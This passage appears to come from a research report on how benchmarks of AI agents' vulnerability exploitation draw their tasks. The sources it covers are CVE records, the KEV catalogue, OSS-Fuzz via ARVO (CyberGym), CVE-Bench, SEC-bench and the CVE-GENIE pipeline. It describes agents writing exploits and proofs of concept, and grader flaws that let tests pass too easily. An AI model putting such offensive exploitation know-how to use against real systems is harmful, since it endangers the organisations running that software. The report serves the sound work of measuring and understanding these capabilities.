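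The Linux kernel is a similar case. Its developers became a CVE numbering authority in February 2024 and now assign a CVE to almost every fix. Jericho (2026) quotes their reason in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*: "any bug could be a security bug". Mondoo found that attackers had exploited only one of the kernel's 5,803 CVEs from 2025, compared with 29 of 1,244 for Windows. A suite that had the same mix as the CVE catalogue would therefore have nearly five times as many Linux kernel tasks as Windows tasks.

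Cyble nevertheless lists the Linux kernel among the projects with five or more KEV additions in 2025. The two figures are compatible because Mondoo counts only CVEs published in 2025, while CISA also adds older flaws to the KEV catalog.

These practices also distort the record of memory bugs. MITRE's ranking counts only CVEs rated for severity under version 3 of the standard scale. Mondoo found that 85% of the kernel's 2025 CVEs had no rating, so the ranking probably omits many kernel memory bugs.

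In his article for a report by the security company Flashpoint, Jericho says that researchers "farm" CVEs by requesting several numbers for the same flaw. One of his main examples is hobby PHP software that an author copies, changes slightly and publishes under another name. The little-known payroll, billing and stock systems in CVE-Bench (UIUC) may be of this general kind, which would make the suite representative of a part of the CVE catalogue that few attackers care about.

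Jericho estimates that at least 4,000 of the CVEs from 2025 were not distinct vulnerabilities, because Flashpoint's database recorded only 44,146 vulnerabilities that year. The estimate is shaky because, as he says, a CVE published in 2025 may concern a flaw disclosed earlier, which could explain part of the difference.

Even the count of a single bug class varies between analysts. Gamblin finds more than 8,000 cross-site scripting flaws in 2025, about 17% of the year's CVEs, while Mondoo finds 6,383, or about 13%. MITRE found that one busy numbering authority often gave a flaw both a specific label and the broader one above it. MITRE removed the broader labels before calculating its ranking because they considerably affected the results.

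Commercial products and browsers also appear to be a growing share of the catalogue, but the main suites still leave them out. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in 2026, compared with 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, up from 309. Both counts rose faster than the catalogue as a whole.

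This shift will also be harder to measure. The US standards agency NIST (2026) runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add details such as severity and bug class to CVEs. Since April 2026, NIST has concentrated on the most critical CVEs because it could not keep up.

### What observers of attacks miss

Records of exploitation avoid the problem of hobby software, but they contain only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. In 2024, CISA added 185 flaws to the KEV catalogue. The security company Edgescan counted 768 flaws first publicly reported as exploited that year, according to Help Net Security's *Download* (2025). Google's researchers counted 127 exploited flaws for 2025. These counts cover different years and use different rules, but a sixfold range leaves a lot of doubt about what a typical exploited vulnerability is.

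CISA's list is also intended for US government agencies. Its alerts warn of risks to "the federal enterprise", and each entry gives an action to take and a due date. Every entry must have a CVE number, which excludes many flaws in cloud services because providers often fix them without requesting one. Mondoo found that 46% of the listed flaws date from before 2021.

The mix of bug classes is unstable because there are so few entries. MITRE ranks only ten exploited classes because the eleventh had just four CVEs, and it warns that a single CVE could change the order from there on. Command injection makes up 11% of the exploited flaws in MITRE's period but 7% of the KEV additions Cyble counted for 2025.

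Zero-day counts depend even more on where researchers look. Charrier and colleagues found 14 zero-days in edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls between an organisation's network and the internet. They consider this an undercount because most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that detects attacks on ordinary computers. Browsers' share of zero-days fell below 10%, which they attribute partly to better defences and partly to attackers becoming harder to observe.

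Mobile zero-days rose from nine in 2024 to 15 in 2025, but attacks on phones did not necessarily increase. Some attacks used three or more flaws in sequence, and researchers recovered more of these sequences in full than in earlier years, so each one can add several zero-days to the count.

Estimates of the share of edge devices also depend on definitions. Mondoo says that edge devices account for 44% of zero-days. In Google's count for 2025, they account for 16%, and all business software and equipment together account for only 48%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, puts edge and security appliances at 14% of exploited flaws of every kind between January and August 2026. A benchmark based on Mondoo's figure would include almost three times as many edge devices as one based on Google's 2025 figure.

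### Choosing a population

No suite could match all three populations at once. For example, a suite with the same share of cross-site scripting as the CVE catalogue would have almost five times the KEV catalogue's share. Which population a suite should represent therefore depends on the question being asked.

Published CVEs are the right population for estimating how many newly disclosed flaws a model could turn into attacks, which defenders need to know whenever a batch of advisories comes out. The duplicates and harmless kernel bugs should be removed first, or a model could look weak for failing to exploit flaws that nobody could exploit. Of the main suites, CVE-Bench (UIUC) is the closest match to published CVEs in software type, but it covers only critical flaws, which were about 8% of the CVEs published in 2025.

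The KEV catalogue is better for judging whether a model could carry out the kinds of attacks that organisations already suffer. Zero-days suit questions about the most capable attackers, such as intelligence services and spyware vendors. A suite of known flaws can match those attackers' targets, but it can't show whether a model would have found the flaws first. The best population for judging the danger to a particular hospital is the software it runs, which none of the three records describes.

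Past exploitation may be a poor guide to what attackers will do with AI, because the KEV catalogue reflects the choices of attackers who had limited time and skill. If AI makes exploits much easier to develop, attackers may start using flaws that were never worth the effort, including those in small web applications. Google's researchers think AI tools may already be helping attackers exploit flaws soon after disclosure. They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. However, Business Standard found no rise in the KEV catalogue by late July.

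The effort of writing exploits probably doesn't fully explain which flaws attackers ignore. Cross-site scripting is old and well understood, yet only about one in 1,000 such flaws appears in the KEV catalogue. Attackers may gain little from most of them, in which case easier exploits would change little and the KEV catalogue would remain a reasonable guide to future targets. Or victims may rarely notice and report the attacks, in which case published vulnerabilities may already resemble what attackers use more closely than the KEV catalogue suggests.

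## How continuous fuzzing supplies C and C++ memory bugs

CyberGym takes its memory bugs from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which automatically produces most parts of a benchmark task, but only for some kinds of software and flaws.

### From a crash to a benchmark task

Mei and colleagues illustrate the process with a bug in ImageMagick, a program that converts and edits images.

OSS-Fuzz only tests projects that have enrolled. To enrol, a project must have public code, and its developers must write a build script and at least one fuzz target, or harness. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe a fuzz target as a function that takes arbitrary bytes, converts them if necessary into something the program can use, and runs the program on them. For an image program, the bytes can be the contents of an image file.

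OSS-Fuzz compiles the project with sanitizers and starts from sample inputs. It changes one of them slightly, perhaps by flipping a single bit, and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, OSS-Fuzz keeps it to change again later. If the input makes the program crash, hang or set off a sanitizer, OSS-Fuzz has found a bug.

When an input crashes a program, OSS-Fuzz checks for duplicates, shortens the input as far as it can and files a report. The report lists the type of crash and the sanitizer that detected it, with a link to the input. OSS-Fuzz rebuilds most projects daily, runs the input again each time and marks the bug as fixed once the program no longer crashes. The report becomes public 30 days after the fix or 90 days after the discovery, whichever comes first.

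ImageMagick's developers fixed their bug the day after OSS-Fuzz found it. But OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix at a commit (a saved set of changes) that only made a minor update to the project's change log. The real fix was among 14 commits that changed 83 files. ARVO finds such fixes by bisection. It builds the version in the middle of the range, runs the crashing input on it, discards the half that can't contain the fix, and repeats. For 14 commits, that takes about four builds.

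By this point, OSS-Fuzz and the project's developers have produced nearly everything a benchmark needs:

| Part of a task | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | The commit just before the fix |
| Build | The project's own build script and container recipe |
| Running target | The fuzz target, compiled with a sanitizer |
| Task description | The developers' message describing the fix |
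| Reference PoC | The input that crashed the program |
| Success check | The sanitizer, run before and after the fix |

All enrolled projects use the same format. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a framework for automated bug-finding systems because it lets the framework target more than 1,000 projects without customisation for each one.

Having a ready-made PoC probably saves the most work. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 75,807 CVEs in which only 4.2% had public exploit code within a year. Mei and colleagues cite a team that spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 reported vulnerabilities, or about ten hours each.

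### What gets through

The enrolment rules exclude closed-source products and any open-source project whose developers haven't written a fuzz target. Many enrolled projects also have few resolved bug reports. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, found that OSS-Fuzz was testing 1,311 projects in September 2025, but only 563 had at least ten. They suspect that many of the others have faulty set-ups or fuzz targets that reach little of the code.

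Fuzz targets also suit some kinds of code better than others. A fuzz target is a function that takes a string of bytes, which works well for an image decoder, a font reader or a tool that unpacks archives. It works poorly for an online shop, which needs a database, user accounts and a series of requests in a sensible order. A developer could write a fuzz target that turns bytes into such a series, but the fuzzer would then have to produce the right requests in the right order by chance, so fuzzing seldom finds attacks with several steps.

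The sanitizers narrow the selection further, since they don't detect errors such as the missing permission check in Tutor LMS. A sanitizer for C can apply the same rule to every program, that it must not touch memory outside the space set aside for it. Permissions have no such general rule, because who may do what differs from one application to the next.

Mei and colleagues acknowledge that ARVO excludes logic flaws and other bugs that produce no visible crash. It also excludes bugs that are hard to trigger reliably, such as race conditions, whose outcome depends on the exact timing of two operations.

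### Why so many of the bugs are reads

Ding and Le Goues sorted 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs reported between 2016 and 2020. They counted 1,590 buffer-overflow reads and only 438 buffer-overflow writes.

However, overflow reads were only 7% of all the bugs. More than half were timeouts, memory exhaustion, null dereferences (in which a program tries to use a pointer that points to nothing) and other faults that mainly make a program unavailable. Few of these reach ARVO, because it includes only bugs that OSS-Fuzz labels as security-relevant. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) notes that OSS-Fuzz does not treat null dereferences as a security risk.

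Ding and Le Goues identify four common bug types that directly threaten the secrecy or integrity of memory: overflow reads, overflow writes, uninitialised values and reads of memory the program has already freed. Among these 3,670 bugs, overflow reads make up 43% and overflow writes 12%. By this rough calculation, much of CyberGym's high share of reads probably comes from removing the crashes that matter less for security.

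That doesn't explain why reads outnumber writes, and Ding and Le Goues offer no cause. One plausible reason is that programs that parse files read a lot, so they have many chances to read too far. Another is that sanitizers record only the first error, which may hide a later write.

Mei and colleagues found that such hiding can be common when they tried to put 177 old bugs back into a single version of GhostPDL, the family of document tools that includes Ghostscript. They succeeded with 45. In 63 of the 132 failures, a shallower bug, such as an uninitialised value, crashed the program before the input could reach the intended one. These were separate bugs, whereas a bad read that hides a bad write can be part of a single flaw, but in both cases the sanitizer's report is incomplete because the program stops before it reaches the later error.

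### How ARVO rebuilds old software

Reproducing a crash requires the version of the program that the input crashes, and old versions are hard to build. Mei and colleagues randomly sampled 100 OSS-Fuzz bugs, and Google's own reproduction tool succeeded on 37. The tool restores the old version of the main program but combines it with current versions of the components it depends on. ImageMagick, for example, relies on 15 components whose interfaces change often.

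ARVO starts from the 8,921 bugs that OSS-Fuzz has labelled as security-relevant, reproducible and fixed, and that remained after Mei and colleagues removed false reports. For each bug, ARVO follows the project's original build but intercepts the commands that download components, so that they fetch the versions from the right date. If a download address no longer works, ARVO substitutes one that the researchers found by hand. They needed only 53 substitutes for eight years of software, because many projects depend on the same files. ARVO keeps a bug only if the input crashes the vulnerable version and not the fixed one.

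This method reproduced 81 of the same 100 bugs. The improvement was greatest for complicated software. Of the 24 bugs in programs with five or more components, Google's tool reproduced none and ARVO reproduced 21. A suite that relied on Google's tool would therefore have favoured simple programs, and ARVO largely removes that skew.

The whole collection now has 6,138 bugs, or 69% of the 8,921. Mei and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 69% and 81% to time, since some programs take hours to compile and ARVO has to build them repeatedly. Their latest complete rebuild took about four weeks on a 192-core server. The human work takes a few hours per season.

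ARVO is less reliable at identifying the fix. Mei and colleagues estimate that 89.4% of the fixes it locates are correct. Most of the incorrect ones stop the crash without repairing the flaw, for example by changing the fuzz target. OSS-Fuzz makes similar mistakes. It once recorded a README edit as the fix for an overflow in libheif, an image library, nearly two years before the developers repaired the flaw.

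Most of ARVO's 6,138 bugs have no CVE number; Mei and colleagues link only 221 (3.6%) to one. Ding and Le Goues found earlier that people rarely request CVEs for OSS-Fuzz bugs, and that the few requests are mostly for memory corruption. Since most of CyberGym's tasks come from ARVO, CyberGym and the CVE catalogue probably have few flaws in common. But the missing CVEs hardly affect the catalogue's overall mix of flaws, because OSS-Fuzz has found roughly 1,400 vulnerabilities a year on average, equal to about 3% of the CVEs published in 2025.

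### How CyberGym selects its tasks

Wang, Shi and colleagues considered every bug that ARVO contained at the time, the newest of which dated from July 2024. They added bugs that OSS-Fuzz disclosed up to April 2025, partly to test whether models did better on flaws they might have seen in training. They then applied three filters:

1. The developers' message about the fix had to give enough information about the flaw, such as its rough location and cause, and could not cover several fixes at once. GPT-4.1 judged the messages and rewrote the good ones as task descriptions, and the researchers checked the rewriting by hand.
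2. The original PoC had to work again before the fix and fail after it.
3. No two tasks could share the same fix or test near-identical programs at the same point of failure.

The first filter probably removes the most bugs. Wang, Shi and colleagues don't give a count for each filter, but in *CyberGym-E2E* a similar check removed about half of the candidates and left some 1,400. Problems with builds and PoCs then removed about 15% of those. The later search for usable tests reduced about 1,200 candidates to 800, and experts rejected a quarter of the remainder.

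Selecting for clear messages may make the tasks easier than a random sample of OSS-Fuzz bugs, because a good explanation of a flaw also helps the agent find it. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that agents reproduced far fewer flaws without a description. The filter also excludes fixes that developers described vaguely, perhaps to avoid alerting attackers. But without the filter, some tasks would require an agent to reproduce a flaw that nobody had identified.

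The third filter matters because ARVO deliberately keeps duplicates, which are useful for testing patches. One fix often covers several ARVO entries, and Mei and colleagues count 1,550 duplicates. After all three filters, CyberGym had 1,368 tasks from ARVO and 139 newer ones.

### What happens to bugs in other languages

OSS-Fuzz also tests projects in Rust, Go, Python, Java and JavaScript. Shirai and colleagues analysed 61,444 bugs from 559 projects, leaving out JavaScript and Swift because only two projects in each language had enough bugs.

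| Main language | Projects | Bugs | Labelled as vulnerabilities | Reproducible in the median project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 264 | 47,128 | About 23% | About 90% |
| C | 78 | 5,364 | About 23% | About 85% |
| Go | 74 | 3,180 | – | About 50% |
| Rust | 35 | 2,664 | Under 10% | About 99% |
| Java | 67 | 2,339 | 46% | About 85% |
| Python | 41 | 769 | Low, like Rust | About 85% |

A dash means that Shirai and colleagues give no figure in their text.

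C and C++ account for 85% of the bugs before any benchmark designer chooses a language. ARVO's requirements then exclude most of the bugs in several other languages. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors, and fewer than 270 Rust bugs are labeled as vulnerabilities. In Python, 79% of the bugs concern control flow, a category that includes failed assertions (checks a program makes on itself). Go bugs are often impossible to reproduce.

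OSS-Fuzz has, by contrast, found about 1,080 Java vulnerabilities, if 46% of its 2,339 Java bugs are labelled as vulnerabilities. That is enough to supply a sizeable suite even after heavy filtering. OSS-Fuzz automatically rates nearly all of them as medium severity, which makes them less attractive, but the main reason they don't reach CyberGym is that Mei and colleagues restricted ARVO to C and C++. They chose those languages because they are widely used and their memory bugs do a lot of damage, and they expect the method to work for other languages. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took both C and Java targets from OSS-Fuzz projects, according to Chin and colleagues, so Java was a practical option.

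### The source and the success check have different effects

CyberGym takes its bugs from a fuzzer and uses sanitizers to check whether an agent has succeeded. Either could explain its narrow range of bug classes. SEC-bench helps separate the two explanations because it uses the same kind of check but starts from CVE records.

Lee and colleagues built SEC-bench partly because they thought ARVO's ready-made PoCs avoided the difficulties of ordinary vulnerability reports. They began with 38,201 entries from OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. Only 4,836 had enough documentation, and 898 of those also had a sanitizer report. AI agents then tried to build each program, produce a working PoC and prepare a fix. They succeeded with 200, at an average cost of $0.87 per attempt.

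Most of the failures occurred when the agents tried to produce a PoC, a step that OSS-Fuzz makes unnecessary. The agents built 82% of the programs but produced a working PoC for only 39% of those they had built. For the PHP interpreter, which is written in C, they produced a PoC in fewer than 10% of cases.

SEC-bench started from CVE records, but it contains much the same kind of bug and is no more varied. Out-of-bounds reads and writes are very common, and use-after-free bugs are also prominent. The projects contributing the most flaws are GPAC, which handles video and other media, with 43, and ImageMagick, with 31. By the concentration measure used earlier, SEC-bench's 29 projects are equivalent to only about nine with equal numbers of tasks, compared with 28 for CyberGym-E2E.

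CVE-Bench (UIUC) also starts from CVE records, but its success check tests for outcomes such as changed data or a new administrator login, and most of its bugs are web flaws. This suggests that a suite's success check affects which broad classes of bug it can contain more than the source of its bugs does.

The comparison is imperfect because Lee and colleagues decided in advance to cover only C and C++, and SEC-bench isn't fully independent of OSS-Fuzz, whose configuration files they adapted to build their targets. But they say they chose these languages because sanitizers are reliable for them, so using sanitizers as the check largely determined the languages too.

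The source more clearly affects which types of memory bugs appear. Null dereferences are prominent in SEC-bench because people request CVEs for them, but ARVO leaves them out because OSS-Fuzz doesn't label them as security bugs. SEC-bench and CyberGym are hard to compare more exactly because SEC-bench classifies bugs by CWE and CyberGym by crash type. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* could match only 31 of OSS-Fuzz's 80 crash types to a CWE found among the same projects' CVEs.

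Switching to a different database would therefore do little to add web flaws to a suite like CyberGym if the sanitizers stayed the same. Lee and colleagues similarly conclude that they would need other ways to verify flaws for their own suite to cover web applications and distributed systems. Those could include sanitizers like the ones CRSBench uses for Java.

### The case for CyberGym's design

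Wang, Shi and colleagues had good reasons to accept these restrictions. One was scale, because a suite that needs ten hours of expert work per flaw is unlikely to reach 1,507 tasks. They also wanted to test important software, and OSS-Fuzz accepts projects that are widely used or critical to the world's computer systems.

Their other main reason is that the result is easy to check. To see whether an agent has reproduced a known flaw, they only have to run its input on two versions of a program. If they asked agents to find new flaws instead, a fair comparison would take many runs, because chance plays a large part in such searches. Research on fuzzing recommends 30 runs of 24 hours each, or 720 hours for every program tested.

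The check confirms that the fix stops the crash, but not which flaw caused it. If a developer fixed two flaws in one commit but mentioned only one, an agent could pass by triggering either. The filter for clear commit messages should make this uncommon.

Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that CyberGym consists mainly of memory bugs, that a fuzzer found all of its bugs, and that the agent always receives the source code. An attacker who targets a commercial product often has only the compiled program, which is usually much harder to understand, so CyberGym measures little of what an agent could do in that situation. They suggest adding web and mobile flaws, more languages and tasks without source code.

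CyberGym can't include flaws that OSS-Fuzz misses, and these probably include some that agents are well suited to finding. For example, some file formats include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file to reveal damage. Almost any random change makes the checksum wrong, so the program may reject the file before reaching the flawed code. A fuzzer has trouble getting past this check, but an agent can read the code and calculate the right number. When Wang, Shi and colleagues examined crashes in the latest versions of OSS-Fuzz projects, they found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities that agents had triggered and years of fuzzing had missed.

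## How selection from CVE records favours open-source web applications

The CVE catalogue covers far more kinds of software than OSS-Fuzz, including commercial products, phones and firmware. But benchmarks built from it still consist largely of open-source web software, because their designers discard most of the catalogue before building any tasks.

### What each rule removes from CVE-Bench (UIUC)

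Zhu and colleagues took the CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept only those rated critical (at least 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale). The scale scores flaws higher if an attacker can reach them over a network than if the attacker needs access to the machine, so this filter removes many flaws in kernels and desktop programs. It also removes most cross-site scripting flaws, the largest class in the CVE catalogue, which usually score lower because a victim has to open a page first.

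Four more rules then applied:

1. The software had to be a web application. This excludes operating systems, browsers, phone apps, firmware and ordinary programs such as an image viewer.
2. It had to be free and open source. This excludes commercial web software, including paid WordPress plugins.
3. The flaw could not depend on one platform, such as Windows. After the second rule, this one probably removes little, since much of the server software that runs only on Windows is commercial.
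4. The researchers had to be able to reproduce the flaw.

Zhu and colleagues don't publish how many candidates each rule removed. The only figure comes from an April 2025 talk by Daniel Kang, whose lab built the suite. He said about half of the CVEs were eliminated at the reproduction stage. Some needed resources that the general public can't get, and for others the vulnerable version was no longer available. Since 40 remained, roughly 80 must have reached that stage.

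At 2025 rates, about 5,900 new CVEs would appear in 45 days, about 470 of them critical. The critical count for 45 days in 2024 was probably somewhat lower. If it was around 400, the rules on web applications, open source and platform together removed roughly four in five critical CVEs, and the reproduction rule then removed half of the rest. Most of the earlier removals probably came from the web-application and open-source rules, which have nothing to do with how hard a flaw is to exploit.

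### Why web applications are easy to turn into tasks

Web applications are practical to use in a benchmark. Container images for WordPress and the common databases are public, so a designer can often start from a working website and add the vulnerable plugin. The application accepts requests through a network port, so the agent needs only the site's address, and not a screen, a mouse or a particular device.

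Zhu and colleagues also had a reason to care about web applications, which they describe in their conference slides as an "entry point for more in-depth attacks". But the benchmark tests only the entry, so an agent that takes over the website gets no credit for moving on to other machines.

The greatest advantage is that a short script can check the result. Zhu and colleagues defined eight attack goals, and an agent succeeds if it achieves any one of them:

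| Goal | What the script checks |
|---|---|
| Denial of service | Whether the site still answers |
| File access | Whether the agent has handed in the correct contents of a protected file |
| File creation | Whether a new file exists at a set place on the server |
| Database modification | Whether the contents of a chosen table have changed |
| Database access | Whether the agent has handed in the contents of a secret table |
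| Administrator login | When the administrator last logged in |
| Privilege escalation | Whether an ordinary user now has administrator rights |
| Outbound service | Whether the application has sent a request to a forbidden server |

Only 24 of the 40 applications have both a login page and a separate database, so some of the goals do not apply to the other 16. Zhu and colleagues left out file deletion because deleting an important file often takes the site offline, which already counts as a successful attack. They acknowledge that the suite will miss successful attacks whose results are not among its goals.

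Even these checks were hard to get right. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes a fault in nine tasks involving databases. The original check searched the database's log for a harmless test command meant to show that an attacker had got through, and it accepted the command even when the database had skipped it. Success rates fell by up to 32.5% once agents had to extract real data. This figure is presumably either a relative fall or a result for the affected tasks alone, because nine tasks are only 22.5% of the suite and could not lower the overall rate by 32.5 percentage points. In two other tasks, the check had counted a failed login as a success. The version that OpenAI used predates these repairs.

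Reproducing each vulnerability also took 5 to 24 person-hours, so the 40 tasks took between 200 and 960 person-hours, not counting any time spent on flaws that the researchers had to abandon. That workload gives a team good reason to choose software that installs in a container and a success check that it can reuse across applications. Zhu and colleagues wrote a separate grader for each application but kept the same eight goals.

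### What a fixed date range does and doesn't prevent

Kang's lab started from a date range to avoid sampling bias. It had earlier tested a team of cooperating agents on 15 vulnerabilities, and the agents exploited up to 60% of them without a description of the flaw. Kang questioned whether AI could exploit 60% of vulnerabilities in the wild, since those 15 might not have been representative. The lab took its next set from a period of a month and a half, and the success rate without a description was only about 10%.

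The drop is too large to be explained by chance in a sample of 15 flaws, and Kang treats it as evidence that the choice of vulnerabilities matters. He may well be right, but the benchmarks differ in other ways too. His lab's earlier benchmarks included medium-severity flaws and tested one specific attack per CVE, whereas CVE-Bench (UIUC) has only critical flaws and accepts any of eight outcomes. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the drop came from better sampling.

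Researchers who pick flaws by hand tend to choose ones they have heard of, ones with good write-ups or ones that their own agent can handle. Requiring them to take every eligible flaw from a fixed date range prevents this, but the dates don't affect what counts as eligible. If Zhu and colleagues extended the range to ten years, the suite would still contain no phones, firewalls or commercial software.

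A short date range can also skew a benchmark's mix of software, because organisations often publish CVEs in batches. According to the publication dates in the appendix by Zhu and colleagues, five of the suite's seven AI applications have CVEs published on 6 June 2024. Had the range ended the day before, the suite would have had 26 tasks, and AI applications would have made up 8% of them instead of 17.5%. Similarly, ten of the 11 WordPress flaws were published between 16 and 23 May.

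Tasks from the same batch can also be closely related. Three of the five AI flaws from 6 June affect the same version of LoLLMs, a program for running language models. For version 2.0 of the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues had to change these tasks so that an agent could not solve all three at once. Sampling the same number of days from across a whole year would still protect against hand-picking and make the mix depend less on a few busy days.

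### Measuring the two steps separately

CVE-Bench (UIUC) can't show whether eligibility or reproduction has more effect on which CVEs a suite includes, because its researchers published neither the list of candidates nor the reasons for each failure. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) report on both steps in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*. They built CVE-GENIE, a system of AI agents that turns CVE entries into working reproductions, and ran it on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025.

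CVE-GENIE works in four stages. It collects the source code, advisory and patch, installs the vulnerable version, writes an exploit, and then writes a program that checks whether the exploit worked. In the last three stages, one agent does the work and another reviews it for mistakes, such as a mock-up built in place of software that the first agent failed to install. When Ullah and colleagues removed the reviewing agents, the system reproduced only eight of 15 CVEs that it could normally reproduce every time.

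CVE-GENIE writes a new check for each flaw, so it isn't limited to memory bugs as sanitizers for C are. For example, it reproduced a flaw in Lunary, a tool for monitoring AI applications, where a missing permission check let anyone delete a stored dataset. CVE-GENIE's check adds a dataset to the database, runs the exploit and tests whether the dataset is gone. This reproduction took 20 minutes and cost $1.68.

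Over three rounds, the system reproduced 428 of the 841 CVEs, or 51%, and its success varied a lot by type of software:

| Type of software | Candidates | Reproduced | Success rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 383 | 171 | 45% | 45.5% | 40.0% |
| Libraries and frameworks | 224 | 163 | 73% | 26.6% | 38.1% |
| AI platforms | 38 | 22 | 58% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
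| Command-line tools | 37 | 18 | 49% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Desktop applications | 34 | 6 | 18% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Cloud software | 33 | 13 | 39% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Operating systems and runtimes | 31 | 15 | 48% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Embedded and networking software | 27 | 11 | 41% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Blockchain and finance | 13 | 1 | 8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Security tools | 12 | 6 | 50% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mobile apps | 7 | 2 | 29% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

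The candidates in the table add up to 839, two short of the stated total. The shares are calculated from 841 and 428.

The change in each share follows from a simple rule:

$$\text{share after} = \text{share before} \times \frac{\text{success rate for the type}}{\text{overall success rate}}$$

Libraries started at 26.6% of the set and were reproduced at a rate of 72.8%, against 50.9% overall, so their share rose to 38.1% (26.6% × 72.8/50.9). A software type's share grows only if its success rate is above the average. The rate for web applications was below it, so reproduction made them less dominant in the set.

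The web skew in this set therefore comes from which CVEs were eligible, since web applications were already the largest group before any agent tried to install anything. Memory bugs made up 3% of the candidates, compared with at least 11% of published CVEs. Operating systems and runtimes (the software that executes programs in languages such as Python) together made up under 4% of the candidates, while operating systems alone made up 19% of the catalogue.

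Many of the libraries, however, are probably parts of websites, since 33 of their 224 flaws are cross-site scripting. Web applications and libraries together rise from 72% of the set before reproduction to 78% after. If most of the libraries count as web software, reproduction may have left the web share about the same or increased it slightly, but web software was already a large majority before reproduction.

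It is harder to say which eligibility rule caused this. According to Ullah and colleagues, a CVE qualified if its entry linked to source code on GitHub or if the affected version's source was otherwise public. They also required a public patch, so that nobody could use their results against unpatched systems. Those rules should admit far more than 841 CVEs. MITRE analysed 39,080 CVEs from almost the same 12 months, and the Linux kernel, whose source and patches are public, received 5,803 in 2025. One likely explanation is that CVE-GENIE finds code through GitHub, while the kernel's entries link to the developers' own site. If so, the way the pipeline finds code excluded more kernel flaws than any deliberate eligibility rule did.

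### Desktop programs fail for reasons other than the bug

Several rows of the table have too few CVEs to give a precise rate. Mobile apps had two successes in seven, so their true rate could be from about 8% to 64%. For desktop applications the range is about 8% to 34%, which is clearly below average, but all six successes came from two of the 13 desktop projects. The difference between libraries and web applications is much more reliable because each group has hundreds of CVEs.

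CVE-GENIE's low success rate on desktop programs might be due to harder bugs. Ullah and colleagues suggest that memory-safety flaws partly explain it, but their figures give this limited support. Across all software, CVE-GENIE reproduced eight of 13 heap overflows and three of ten use-after-free bugs, for a combined rate of 48% (11 of 23), close to the overall rate.

Cross-site scripting allows a better test because it occurs in all three types of software. CVE-GENIE reproduced 21 of 33 such flaws in libraries, 44 of 99 in web applications and none of seven in desktop programs. The desktop sample is small, but because the bug class is the same throughout, the type of software probably also affects the reproduction rate.

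The most likely reason is that CVE-GENIE can only use a command line. It can install a library and call the faulty function directly, but it can't click a button in a window. Ullah and colleagues say that this also prevents it from reproducing many web flaws that an attacker triggers through a page. The system also can't use a proof of concept published as an image or a video.

Poor documentation also excludes software. CVE-GENIE was limited to $5 and 45 minutes per CVE, and 198 attempts failed because they exceeded one of these limits, mostly on web applications whose CVE entries or installation instructions lacked detail. It could not build any of the vulnerable versions of Discourse, a forum application, because the instructions in the source code only link to a website that the agents could not open. A suite built this way will favour projects that keep complete instructions with their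 code, whether or not those projects matter more to attackers.

A missing PoC was less of an obstacle, since 231 of the 428 reproduced CVEs had none in their advisory. Patches helped considerably because they show which lines were wrong. Removing the patch reduced successes on the 15 easy CVEs to ten, even though the agents still had the advisory and any PoC. Open-source software therefore has two advantages, because agents can install its public code and use its public patches to locate the bug.

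### Libraries are easier than services with several parts

For *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues searched the OSV database for seven types of web flaw and found 744 candidates. To keep the experiments manageable, they removed every project with more than 30 MB of code, which left 224. Further checks, including whether the software was really a web application and whether the exact vulnerable version was available, reduced these to 80.

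The size limit removed 70% of the candidates, far more than the other checks did. It must have excluded many large applications, which often have the most users, although it was not based on language, bug class or severity. CVE-Bench (NAACL), by contrast, requires thousands of GitHub stars and so favours popular projects.

Liu and colleagues built and tested all 80 environments by hand, then asked agents to set up each environment and reproduce the flaw from the source code and the CVE description. The best combination was the coding agent OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, which reproduced 22.5% of the flaws within three attempts.

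| Type of flaw | Flaws | Installed the software | Reproduced the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution | 8 | 75% | 63% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 5 | 80% | 60% |
| Path traversal | 11 | 45% | 36% |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 | 21% | 16% |
| Server-side request forgery | 13 | 15% | 15% |
| Remote code execution | 12 | 8% | 8% |
| SQL injection | 12 | 8% | None |

The number of flaws of each type can be calculated from the percentages that Liu and colleagues report. Prototype pollution is a flaw in JavaScript code that lets an attacker change properties shared by many objects in a program. In this study it occurs in libraries, which take little more than an install command to set up. The other six types occur in running services, which may need a database, a web server and several settings that must be compatible with each other.

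The first two rows contain only 13 flaws between them, so their exact rates mean little. The two columns follow each other closely because the agents usually reproduced a flaw once they had installed the software, and they had nothing to attack without it.

A second experiment on the 12 SQL injection flaws shows that OpenHands could often trigger them once it had login access. When Liu and colleagues gave it a login token (the code a website issues to a user who has logged in), it triggered 67% of the flaws. It triggered 50% when it had to log in by itself, and 8% when it had no information about logging in. They had banned browsers for all the agents, so an agent could not fill in a login form as a person would.

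An automated builder with the same weaknesses would produce a web suite with many library flaws and very little SQL injection, even though SQL injection is common in the catalogue. Someone looking only at the finished suite might conclude that agents rarely encounter SQL injection, when the agents had failed to set up the databases.

### Will automated builders widen coverage?

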